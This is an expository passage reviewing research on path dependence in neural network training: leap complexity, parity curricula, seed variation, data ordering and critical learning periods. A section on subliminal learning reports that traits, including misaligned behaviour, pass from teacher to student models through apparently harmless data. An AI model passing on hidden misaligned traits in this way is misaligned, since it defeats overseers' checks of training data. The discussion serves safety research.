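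In wider networks, an early advantage can decide which neurons come to dominate. *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race* (Pinson, 2026) analysed networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. Neurons whose weights happen to point close to a useful direction grow exponentially faster than the rest. As they reduce the loss, they also reduce the gradient that would have developed the other neurons. In a classification task built from small photographs, a neuron's direction before training largely predicted its final size. This is an example of Hebbar and Hubinger's suggestion that early features can remove the gradient for competing ones. It explains why particular neurons dominate, but a run in which other neurons dominated could still compute the same function.

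### Leap and the staircase

The balanced network's gradient vanished at a single point, but a network with many inputs can start with hardly any gradient. For example, suppose there are d inputs, each +1 or −1 at random, and the target is the product x₁x₂x₃, which is the parity of three bits. Knowing x₁, or even both x₁ and x₂, gives no information about the product, so a network that has found two of the three variables predicts no better than one that has found none.

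The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, an example of a staircase function, involves the same three variables but is much easier to learn. The variable x₁ correlates with the target by itself, so the network finds it quickly. Once the network responds to x₁, the term x₁x₂ gives it a signal about x₂, and the last term then does the same for x₃.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, turned this contrast into a measure, the leap. Write the target as a sum of products of inputs, put the products in some order, and count the new variables that each one introduces. The largest count is the cost of that order, and the leap is the cost of the cheapest order. If Sᵢ is the set of variables in the i-th product,

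Leap = min over orders of maxᵢ |Sᵢ \ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sᵢ₋₁)|

The staircase has leap 1 because each term adds one variable. The product x₁x₂x₃ alone has leap 3. The function x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ has leap 4 because, even in the best order, its terms add one new variable, then two, then four.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that the number of training steps grows as

steps ~ d^max(Leap − 1, 1)

when every step uses a fresh example. Each step also costs computation in proportion to d for every neuron, so total computing time grows as d^max(Leap, 2). With 100 inputs, the conjecture gives these orders of magnitude:

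| Target | Leap | Steps when d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 100 |
| x₁x₂ | 2 | 100 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 1,000,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | 10,000,000,000 |

The formula leaves out constants and logarithms, so these figures can't be used to forecast an actual run. But the last two rows show that adding an intermediate term, the three-variable product, to the target cuts the scale of the six-variable problem by a factor of a million.

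The exponent comes from the strength of the initial signal. In a randomly initialised network, the gradient's correlation with a product of k of d variables is about d^(−(k−1)/2) along the relevant variables, which is 0.01 for three variables out of 100. To average out random noise, training needs examples in proportion to the inverse square of this signal, and (1/0.01)² is 10,000.

In simulations by Abbe and colleagues, the loss fell as the theory describes. They trained a network of 300 neurons on a sum of four nested products, which used 1, 5, 9 and 14 of the 100 inputs. The loss stayed on a plateau until the network learned the next group of variables, then dropped sharply and settled on another plateau. On each plateau, the network is near a saddle, like the balanced network's at (0, 0). In another experiment, with 500 bell-curve (Gaussian) inputs, they trained a five-layer network on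 a cubic function of one variable, chosen to be uncorrelated with the variable itself. The network stalled on this target, but not when they added the variable itself to it.

The same order of learning appears in functions that were not designed as staircases. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) considers a network learning to imitate the sum of two ReLU neurons. The direction midway between the two neurons has leap 1, and the direction that separates them has leap 2. The network's neurons first move towards the midway direction and only later split apart.

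### How much of the conjecture is proved

An earlier paper by the same three researchers covered functions of leap 1. For larger leaps, Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for networks with one hidden layer, Gaussian inputs, and targets built from nested products, where each product contains the previous one. They simplified the training by training the first layer before the second, freezing one set of weights, and keeping the others from growing too large. Under these conditions, the first layer finds all the relevant variables within the conjectured number of steps. For a single product, they also proved the converse, that a small network whose first layer stops training much earlier can't fit the target at all.

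The general lower bound applies to algorithms that obtain only noisy averages over the data. For inputs of +1 and −1, such algorithms provably need on the order of d^Leap queries. The bound doesn't cover ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which looks at individual examples, although the matching exponents suggest that it faces the same obstacle. For Gaussian inputs, the proved exponent is only half as large. The conjecture excludes some exceptional functions, because certain exact combinations of coefficients make even a leap-1 function slow to learn.

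The assumption that each example is used only once matters a good deal. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) proved that using each batch just twice lets gradient descent make progress on a much broader class of functions than staircases. Fine-tuning often goes over the same data several times, so a function with a large leap may be easier to learn there than the formula implies.

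The leap is useful for studying path dependence mainly because it shows what an earlier stage of training would have to supply. If a network already responds to x₁ and x₂, it needs to find only one more variable to learn x₁x₂x₃. The conjecture doesn't quite establish this, because it assumes random initial weights and a target that stays the same throughout training. Results on curricula come closer, because in them the first stage of training does prepare the network for the second.

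### Curricula that make parities learnable

A curriculum changes which examples come first without changing the target function. Parities are a natural test of curricula because networks can represent them but gradient descent has difficulty learning them. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) shows that gradient descent can't learn the whole class of parities in a polynomial number of steps.

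Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, proposed starting with inputs in which nearly every bit is +1. A single −1 then changes the answer if it falls on a relevant bit and makes no difference if it falls elsewhere. If each bit has average value μ and the parity involves k bits, the covariance between the answer and a relevant bit is

μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1)

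and for an irrelevant bit it is zero. With 20 relevant bits and μ = 0.95, this comes to about 0.037. When +1 and −1 are equally likely, μ is zero and the signal disappears.

A network trained only on such lopsided inputs fits them but still fails on balanced ones, which it has almost never seen. It has learned which bits matter, though, and a second stage of training on balanced inputs then teaches it the full function. Cornacchia and Mossel proved that a two-stage curriculum of this kind lets a network with one hidden layer learn the parity of any even number k of the d input bits in polynomial time. In one version of the theorem, the computation grows roughly as d³k⁸. Without a curriculum, gradient methods of limited precision face a lower bound whose exponent grows with k.

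One test of the method used the parity of 20 bits out of 100, for which there are about 5 × 10²⁰ possible sets of relevant bits. A network of 100 hidden neurons learned the function in 16,000 epochs with the curriculum, but had made no measurable progress after 25,000 without it. The curriculum network's error on balanced inputs stayed at one half, no better than guessing, throughout the first stage and dropped to zero soon after the second stage began. An accuracy test on balanced inputs at the end of the first stage therefore could not have distinguished a network about to learn the parity from one that had learned nothing.

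The two networks in this comparison differ in their data as well as its order, because the one without a curriculum never receives the lopsided inputs. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) removes much of that difference. Both of its training methods draw on the same mixture, in which a small fraction ρ of the examples are sparse, meaning few of their bits are −1. The curriculum uses only the sparse examples at first and then the full mixture, while the standard method draws from the full mixture at every step.

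They proved that the curriculum can teach a network with one hidden layer any parity of a fixed number of bits in about d steps. The standard method needs more when sparse examples are rare enough and the parity has at least six bits. If ρ is below d⁻⁴, for example, it needs on the order of d² steps or more. For 100 inputs, the scales are 100 steps against 10,000. The proof limits the accuracy that training on the unordered mixture can reach after T steps to at most

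½ + (TPA/τ) · √(1/N + cρ²μ^(4k) + 1/B)

Here P is the number of weights, A the largest gradient allowed, τ the amount of noise added to each gradient, N the number of possible sets of k bits, c a constant that depends on k, and B the batch size. The term with ρ measures how much the sparse examples help. It is close to zero when they are rare, because thousands or millions of ordinary examples outweigh them in every batch.

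The theorem for standard training assumes extremely large batches of at least about 1/ρ² examples, which for ρ = d⁻⁴ and 100 inputs means 10¹⁶ examples per step. It also assumes added gradient noise, because no one knows how to prove such lower bounds for ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The two methods share a pool of data, but in the same number of steps, the curriculum network trains on a far larger number of sparse examples. So the theorem shows that choosing the first examples well can save steps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of order.

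Experiments under more ordinary conditions gave mixed results. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi trained a network with four hidden layers on the parity of five bits out of 100, with batches of 64 and no added noise. The curriculum saved many training steps when sparse examples were rare, but it was harmful when they made up half the data. It also helped with some sums of products but not with others, such as ½(x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆), where it made hardly any difference. They concluded that their curriculum mostly helps a network learn the product with the fewest variables, so the later steps of a staircase may need a different curriculum.

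### Functions that defeat a fixed number of stages

Cornacchia and Mossel also constructed functions, called Hamming mixtures, for which a network can learn the wrong thing in an early stage of training. If the number of +1 bits in the input is at or below a threshold, the function outputs the parity of the bits in group A; otherwise, it outputs the parity of group B, which shares no bits with A.

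Suppose there are 1,000 input bits, the threshold is 400, and a curriculum raises the share of +1 bits from 10 per cent to 30 per cent and then to 50 per cent. In the 30 per cent stage, the number of +1 bits is usually within about 15 of 300, so practically every example in the early stages has the parity of group A as its label. In the final stage the count is around 500, and practically every label is the parity of group B. The network has by then learned which bits belong to A, but this doesn't help it find B, so it has to learn the new parity from balanced inputs as if there had been no curriculum.

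A further stage at 45 per cent would give this network useful examples of group B. But with enough inputs, the longer curriculum would also fail if the threshold lay between 45 and 50 per cent. The negative theorem extends this reasoning to every curriculum that has a bounded number of stages and ends on balanced inputs. For each one, there is a Hamming mixture that it fails to teach. If group B grows with the number of inputs, a fully connected network of any depth trained on that mixture by noisy gradient descent does no better than chance after any polynomial number of steps. The mixture can differ from one curriculum to another, so the theorem doesn't give a single function that every curriculum fails to teach. Cornacchia and Mossel conjecture that a gradual change from lopsided to balanced inputs would succeed on all these mixtures.

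The two results are consistent. An early stage helps when it reveals variables that the later function also uses, and no amount of early training helps if it reveals the wrong ones. A developer who wanted to prepare a model for a later skill would therefore need to know what the skill depends on, which is given for parities but not for most real skills.

### From parities to language models

These theorems assume a fully connected network that treats all inputs alike before training, independent input bits, and a target that is a single exact formula. In text, by contrast, words depend heavily on their neighbours, so partly understanding a sentence usually improves prediction a little, and a single pretraining loss depends on very many skills. A text corpus probably resembles a staircase more often than an isolated parity, though nobody has measured the leap of a real language task. A missing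 signal may be a bigger problem in reinforcement learning, where a model that never samples a correct answer gets no reward to learn from.

The initial weights differ too. A pretrained language model already responds to many features of its input, so counting a new function's variables as if training began from random weights would overstate how hard the function is to learn. The relevant quantity would be the leap from the model's current state. That is harder to define, because the variables would be the model's internal features rather than its inputs, and researchers would first have to identify those features.

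Some evidence suggests that the general pattern extends to transformers, though it doesn't establish that the exponents do. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which transformers learned interactions among few variables before interactions among many. Parity-like functions are also hard for transformers. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites Hahn and Rofin's explanation that the solutions are sharp, meaning that small changes to the weights ruin them. These results don't establish whether real language models acquire their skills in a consistent order, which would require evidence from repeated training runs.

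Whether a network learns in stages may depend on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) studied simplified attention layers, in which gradient flow develops one attention head at a time while the others stay near zero. With a simplified version of Muon, an optimiser that evens out the strength of each update across directions in the weights, the heads no longer developed one at a time. If the same holds in full-sized models, two models trained on the same data in the same order but with different optimisers could differ in whether one mechanism has time to form before the next begins.

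## Do repeated training runs end in the same place?

The theory of gradient descent doesn't settle whether full-sized networks reach the same result every time. Researchers test this by training many networks with the same recipe, changing only the random seed. In a more controlled version, they train two copies of a network on the same batches and slightly alter one copy at a chosen point in training. They then compare the finished networks' loss, answers to unfamiliar kinds of input, and internals.

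### A change to one weight

In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues trained a small image classifier, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs. At a chosen step they copied the network and added a little noise to the copy's weights. Both networks then trained on the same batches with the same random cropping and flipping, so any difference at the end had to come from the added noise.

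They measured the difference mainly with the loss barrier. If θ and θ′ are the weights of the two finished networks and L is the loss, then

barrier = max over α between 0 and 1 of [L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′)]

To measure the barrier between two networks, researchers mix their weights in every proportion and find the largest increase in loss compared with the networks themselves. A barrier near zero means the networks lie in the same valley of the loss surface, while a high barrier means a ridge separates them.

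Two networks can have a barrier between them even if they behave identically. For example, a network with two weights and output w₁w₂x copies its input perfectly when the weights are (1, 1) and when they are (−1, −1). Halfway between these settings, at (0, 0), the output is always zero and the loss is ½, so the barrier is ½.

Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight at the start of training could produce a large barrier. The same perturbations had much less effect when made 0.5 per cent of the way through training, and after the halfway point only noise about a tenth as large as the initial weights produced any barrier. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, found a similar change from sensitive to stable training in two image classifiers. In one, VGG-16, the change came at about step 2,500. Before then, a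 perturbation of size 10⁻⁷ led to high barriers and different predictions on test images.

Kwok and colleagues tested whether the barriers arose because the twins had learned the same neurons in a different order, in which case both would compute the same function. They reordered one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible, and the barriers did not shrink. The twins' internal activations also differed more after earlier and larger perturbations. These results suggest that the twins had learned different functions, although a better matching method might still lower the barriers.

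The functions may not differ much. Zhou and colleagues cite a finding that two independently trained networks disagree on about as many test images as each gets wrong, so networks with 8 per cent error would normally disagree on about 8 per cent of images. The CIFAR-10 tests used the same kind of photographs as training, so they don't show whether the twin networks would classify unfamiliar images differently.

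Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were far more stable during fine-tuning than randomly initialised ones, but more pretraining did not always make them more stable. They fine-tuned checkpoints of the language model MultiBERT on five tasks. On two of these, the final pretraining checkpoint, at 2 million steps, produced larger barriers than the checkpoints from 20,000 and 200,000 steps. Perturbations early in fine-tuning also had more effect than later ones. A new stage of training can therefore begin with its own sensitive period, even if the network had become stable by the end of the previous stage.

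### The same training data, different rules

Seeds matter most when several rules fit the training data. An early demonstration, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), reported that models with similar test scores can generalise very differently. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) studied this pattern with enough seeds to show how the results were distributed.

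Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote each answer backwards and received hints marking the positions of the digits, which makes it easier to generalise to longer sums. The team trained 200 models at each size, each with a different random seed. At many sizes, the results were bimodal, with some runs handling the longer sums well, others badly, and few in between.

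When the scores of repeated runs fall into two clusters, gradual improvement can look sudden. Suppose failed runs score 5 per cent and successful ones 90 per cent, and a larger model raises the share of successful runs from 30 to 60 per cent. The average score rises from 30.5 to 56 per cent, but the most common score jumps from 5 to 90 per cent. A laboratory that trained one model at each size could easily conclude that the ability had appeared at the larger size, when it had only become more likely.

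The addition results followed this pattern. As models grew, the share of runs that scored above 20 per cent mostly rose gradually, while the most common score jumped. There was also a real threshold, with highly successful runs appearing suddenly once models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. Above it, the same architecture succeeded with some seeds and failed with others, so limits on what the network can represent can't explain these failures.

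All-or-nothing scoring can create artificial jumps, because an answer with one wrong digit counts as a complete failure. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured the highest loss on any token in each answer, which changes smoothly as the model improves, and the two clusters remained. A larger model is also not always more likely to succeed. On a counting task with 250 seeds per size, widening the models reduced the share of successful runs over part of the range of widths, even though the successful runs kept improving.

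A grammar experiment shows more clearly how runs can learn different rules. The models learned to turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could get every training question right by moving the main auxiliary verb, which is the correct rule, or by moving the first auxiliary. The rules give different answers for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The correct question is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", but the first-auxiliary rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

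Zhao and colleagues also trained the models to copy statements, and varied the share whose structure favoured the correct rule. When 90 per cent of the statements had this structure, most six-layer models scored 100 per cent on the new questions, but some scored zero. Three-layer models clustered around 70 per cent and applied neither rule consistently. In this experiment, the larger models were individually more consistent but differed more from one another.

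Hebbar and Hubinger listed distinct clusters like these as a sign of high path dependence. Grammar is far simpler than a model's goals, but the experiment shows that changing only the random seed can split models into such clusters.

The evidence from larger language models is weaker. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, randomised the final attention layer and the output layer, and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU, a multiple-choice test. When MMLU made up 10 per cent of the data, the 80 smaller models' scores formed two clusters, one near zero and the other at or above 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. The split therefore mainly reflects whether a model had relearned to answer in the multiple-choice format. The larger models all scored around 25 per cent or higher, but they trained for five epochs rather than two, so size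 may not explain the whole difference.

### What different runs have in common

Predictions of ordinary words vary much less. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained three kinds of language model (transformer, Mamba and RWKV), with six seeds each, and compared the probabilities they gave to words in natural sentences. At every measured step from step 80 onwards, the correlation across seeds and architectures was at least 0.93. At that level, one model's predictions account for about 86 per cent of the variation in another's.

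The models also passed through the same phases. Their predictions most closely followed the frequency of single words at first, then of word pairs, then triples, and so on up to sequences of five. Across a larger collection of models, these frequencies and the similarity in meaning between a word and its context explained up to 98 per cent of the variation in predictions. All of these come from the text, so any network that learns to predict the text well has to learn them. But a correlation over many thousands of ordinary words would hardly change if two models used different rules for a rare kind of question.

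In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested their implicit curriculum hypothesis, which is that models learn skills in a stable order during pretraining, with combined skills coming after their parts. They used 91 simple tasks and checkpoints from the first trillion tokens of training. One combined task was to turn "run" into "RUNNING", which requires forming the word and capitalising it. The models came from four families, had between 410 million and 13 billion weights, and were trained on different data.

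For each model, researchers ranked the tasks by when its accuracy on each one first passed 80 per cent. The rank correlation between models, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came early, followed by simple changes to words, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally harder combinations.

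The 0.81 correlation probably overstates how closely the models' learning orders agree. Liu and colleagues tied all the tasks a model never learned for last place, so tasks too hard for both models in a pair count as agreement. The correlations also dropped substantially when they counted a skill as learned once the model reached a fraction of its own best score, instead of a fixed accuracy. They defend the fixed threshold by arguing that a weak model can reach most of its own best score without being able to do the task.

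Models learned combined tasks no earlier than either part in 54 of 76 cases, before one part in 19, and before both in three. This order resembles the staircase functions in the theory of leaps, but it doesn't establish that learning the parts helps a model learn the combination. If a model gets each of two independent steps right 85 per cent of the time, it gets both right only about 72 per cent of the time. The combination would then pass the 80 per cent threshold later than the parts even if practising them separately didn't help.

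Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared the networks' internals rather than their behaviour. They trained a two-layer transformer with 3 million weights four times, using a different random seed each time, which changed both the initial weights and the order of the batches. For each of its 16 attention heads, they estimated how the loss on each token varied with the overall loss when the head's weights changed slightly. This gave 16 numbers per token, which they reduced to a position on a two-dimensional map.

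In all four seeds, similar kinds of token, such as word endings, numbers and repeated sequences, tended to occupy the same parts of the map. The maps also developed similarly during training, though with some differences. But a map of this kind would look the same if two heads swapped functions, so similar maps don't mean that the same head has the same function in each network. In the seed examined most closely, a single direction accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the 16 numbers. Much of the shared shape may therefore reflect one broad property of the tokens rather than many separate mechanisms.

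### The same features, encoded differently

Networks that learn the same features can differ in how compactly they store them. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of learning the same task. In steady learning, accuracy improves on training examples and new ones together. In grokking, the network fits its training examples early but generalises only much later. The researchers switched between the two by multiplying the initial weights by a constant, keeping the data, architecture and regularisation the same.

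One task was addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 112 + 3 gives 2. In both kinds of run, most neurons responded mainly to a single frequency in a wave-like representation of the numbers. In the other task, the networks classified snapshots of a simple model of a magnet as ordered or disordered, and in both kinds of run they learned to calculate each snapshot's energy. *Same features, different encodings*, a conference abstract by Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton, reports that the features also matched in a third task, recognising handwritten digits.

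Manning-Coe and colleagues then tested how many of the smallest weights they could delete while the networks stayed accurate. On the addition task, networks that learned steadily from small initial weights could lose many more weights than grokked networks. In the most extreme case, deleting 95 per cent of the weights reduced accuracy by 5 per cent. However, that network had been trained with ten times the usual penalty on large weights, and its wave-like representation was starting to break down. The advantage of steady learning disappeared when they raised the batch size from 64 to 200, and they found no clear equivalent in the magnet task.

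The size of the initial weights may have caused the difference directly, whether or not the network generalised late. Either way, finding the same features in two networks doesn't show that their weights are equally easy to prune, and may not show that they are equally easy to retrain. The balanced and lopsided two-weight networks computed the same function but learned a new one at very different speeds. Manning-Coe and colleagues did not test whether their compact and less compact networks also learn new functions at different speeds.

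### Traits that pass between related models

Subliminal learning tests whether two models respond alike to the same further training. Cloud and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues describe it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They remove any output that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a student model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes answers that it loves cats. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that this worked in the original experiments as long as the teacher and student shared a base model.

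A short calculation shows why a shared starting point would help. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave it the trait. Let J be the matrix of slopes of the model's outputs with respect to its weights on the number lists. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first step changes its weights by

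ηJᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and Δ is η|JΔ|², which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on numbers therefore tends to move the student's weights in the direction that produced the love of cats. A student with different initial weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The calculation assumes that the teacher got its trait from training, but the cat-loving teacher got its trait from a prompt. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites evidence that such a prompt works much like adding a fixed vector to the model's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Another study it cites found that the transfer depends on the few tokens where teachers with different traits would choose different numbers. Excluding those tokens from training mostly prevented the transfer.

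Later experiments show that a shared starting point helps but isn't necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the initial weights, data order, training text, model size and architecture across pairs of teachers and students. It found statistically significant transfer in every condition. Traits passed in both directions between Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million weights, which can't share initial weights because their layers have different sizes. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that the signal transfers less well between different models, because it depends partly on features specific to the model that produced it.

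The effect also depends on how the student trains. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank limits how many independent directions it can change. A preference for cats passed to the student most strongly at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while training all the weights removed the effect. The system prompt also mattered. Before training, a Qwen model named wolves 8.9 per cent of the time. After training at rank 32 with its usual system prompt, it named them 50.4 per cent of the time with that prompt and 12.9 per cent without it. The seed used to generate the number lists mattered much more than the seed used to train the student.

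Harmful behaviour can pass between models in the same way. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained students on harmless prompts with misaligned teachers. Students that wrote their own answers, with the teacher only scoring each token, became misaligned more often than students that imitated the teacher's answers. Every student started from the same aligned model as its teacher, so the experiment can't show how much the shared starting point contributed. It does show that checking the text a student learns from is not enough to make the training safe.

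### Why agreement between seeds doesn't rule out an effect of order

Whether repeated training runs end in the same place depends largely on what is compared. Average word predictions and the rough order in which models learn simple skills vary little between runs, because the training text strongly constrains them. Runs differ more in which rule they learn when the training examples fit several, and in skills that the model barely has the capacity to learn. Individual weights vary the most.

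Variation between seeds doesn't show that data order matters, because changing the seed usually changes the initial weights as well. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier study of fine-tuned language models in which initial weights and data order contributed equally to the variation in performance. Separating their effects requires holding one fixed while changing the other, which most seed studies don't do.

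Comparing runs with different random seeds is a poor way to predict the effect of deliberately reordering the data, as it is for other deliberate interventions, because shuffled runs all see much the same mix of data throughout training. Suppose half the documents in a large corpus are code and half are prose. In a random shuffle, the share of code among the first 10,000 documents has a standard deviation of half a percentage point, so it is almost always between 48 and 52 per cent. The chance that a shuffle starts with 10,000 documents of code is about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Two hundred seeds could therefore produce nearly identical models even if training on all the code first would produce a very different one.

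## Experiments that change what a network learns first

Randomly shuffling the training data changes early training very little, so researchers deliberately train networks differently at first, then compare how quickly and how well they learn the same later task.

An early stage of training can look helpful in one comparison and harmful in another. Suppose a network trains for 1,000 steps on French and then 1,000 on German. Comparing it with a network trained only on German for 1,000 steps shows what the French stage added. Comparing it with one trained only on German for 2,000 steps shows what the network lost by spending half its training on French. Neither comparison isolates the effect of order, because the two networks see different data.

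### Spare neurons and a second task

Manning-Coe and colleagues found that networks can store the same features more or less compactly, but didn't test whether this affects later learning. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Grokking Can Be Steered*. They trained small networks to add on a 31-hour clock. Once a network could add pairs of numbers that weren't in its training data, they switched it to a new operation and counted the epochs until it got 90 per cent of unseen pairs right.

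They prepared two kinds of addition network. Standard training produced a concentrated circuit, in which some neurons did most of the work. For the other kind, they rescaled the gradients so that every neuron in the first hidden layer received an equally strong learning signal, and the circuit spread over the whole layer. They measured the spread from the size aⱼ of each neuron's outgoing weights:

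effective number of neurons = (Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ²

The result is 256 if all 256 neurons in the layer have equally large outgoing weights, and 1 if only one neuron has any. The concentrated circuits averaged about 154 and left about 84 neurons nearly unused, while the distributed circuits averaged about 254. Both kinds of network added in the same way, by representing each number as an angle on a circle and adding the angles.

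| Starting network | Epochs to learn subtraction | Epochs to learn multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1,410 | 1,200 |
| Concentrated addition circuit | 640 | 1,800 |
| Distributed addition circuit | 1,540 | 1,940 |

Subtraction uses the same angles as addition but combines them differently. The concentrated networks learned subtraction more than twice as fast as fresh ones, but the distributed networks gained nothing from knowing addition. When Sager and colleagues deleted the unused neurons from the concentrated networks, accuracy on addition stayed the same, but learning subtraction took 1,204 epochs instead of 652. The distributed networks in that comparison took 1,480, so the unused neurons account for about two thirds of the gap.

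Multiplication doesn't use these angles, and every network already trained on addition learned multiplication more slowly than a fresh network did. A task such as a + b + 7 requires only a change to the final output, and both kinds of addition network learned tasks like this 2.3 to 6.6 times faster than fresh networks. Spare neurons gave no consistent advantage on these tasks.

To check that the shape of the circuit was responsible, Sager and colleagues also made both versions from the same trained addition network. The distributed version still took longer to learn subtraction, needing 1,052 epochs compared with 608 for the other version.

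Large language models probably do not have a similar reserve of idle neurons. In a language model with 30 million weights, about 24 per cent of the neurons in the feed-forward layers were nearly unused after training with Adam and an ordinary penalty on large weights. With the widely used AdamW, the figure was 0.9 per cent. If language models learn related tasks quickly, idle neurons are probably not the main reason.

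### A lead that lasted for 100 billion tokens

In *What Should Data Teach?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) came closer to changing only the order of the data. They trained two versions of a language model with about 1.5 billion weights on the same 100 billion tokens. One version received the data in the ordinary way. The other started with 1.2 billion tokens that the researchers had selected from the same pool, then continued as usual.

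Chen and colleagues selected examples to speed up the development of a circuit that looks things up in earlier text. If 7 followed "dax" earlier, the model should predict 7 when "dax" appears again. To do this, it has to link each token to the one before it, find the earlier "dax", and copy what came next. The linking step became usable early in both versions, but the finding step lagged, so they chose examples that strongly influence the components that do the finding.

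The version with the selected start needed 82 billion tokens to reach the validation score that the ordinary version had at 100 billion, and it was still ahead in every domain at the end of training. Using 18 billion fewer tokens is a large effect for a selection that made up 1.2 per cent of the data, but the difference in loss may be small, because loss falls slowly late in training. The experiment can't show whether the ordinary version would eventually catch up. A lead that lasts this long is evidence of path dependence, though weaker than two models settling permanently into different solutions. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison in three independent runs, but only up to 3 billion tokens.

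In a smaller model, with 160 million weights, the researchers varied only the order of the selected examples. Starting with examples that exercised the whole circuit and then concentrating on the finding step worked better than mixing the two kinds or reversing the order. The better order improved predictions of mathematics and code but not of web text. When asked about 435 facts from web pages, models trained in either order did much better when given the relevant passage, because they could already look information up but lacked the facts.

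The timing of the selection also mattered. Chen and colleagues compared the examples that most influenced the half-formed circuit with those that most influenced the finished one. After 1.2 billion tokens, training on the first set gave 2.6 per cent lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text). So inspecting a finished circuit may not reveal which data would have built it fastest. In the parity curricula, the useful early examples followed from the mathematics, but here the researchers had to examine the circuit while it was forming.

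### When an early stage does lasting harm

Older experiments on image classifiers found that early training can leave a network worse off. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) borrowed the idea of a critical period from biology, where it means an early window in which a temporary loss of sensory input causes permanent impairment. They first trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 photographs blurred by shrinking them from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again. They varied the length of this stage but always followed it with 160 epochs of training on sharp images.

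Networks recovered if the blur ended early enough. If it continued beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error rate was up to three times that of a network trained only on sharp images. In tests where the blur lasted 40 epochs and began at different points in training, it did the most damage when it began around epoch 30 and had little or no effect when it began late.

Lost training time can't explain the lasting harm from blurring, because replacing the photographs with pure noise did less harm. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network trained on blurred images learns that photographs have no fine detail, while one trained on noise learns nothing about photographs. Turning the images upside down or swapping the class labels did no lasting damage.

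To see what had changed inside the networks, the researchers used Fisher information, which measures how much the output probabilities change when a weight moves slightly. The total across the network rose quickly at first and then fell, even while accuracy was still improving, and sensitivity to blur closely followed this curve. The most influential weights were in the middle layers of networks trained on sharp images, but in the top layer of networks trained on blurred ones. Returning to sharp images early moved the influence back to the middle layers, but returning late didn't. This fits the idea that the way a network divides work among its layers becomes fixed early in training, although the matching curves don't show that this causes the damage from blur.

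Achille and colleagues concluded that no amount of further training could overcome the deficit, but an extra 160 epochs can't establish that. A shrinking step size doesn't explain the result, because the effect also appeared when the step size was constant. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) showed that critical periods can also occur in networks with several layers but no nonlinearities, where they depend mainly on the number of layers and the structure of the data. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) notes that earlier work placed these periods early in training without saying at which epoch, and investigates how to identify them during a run.

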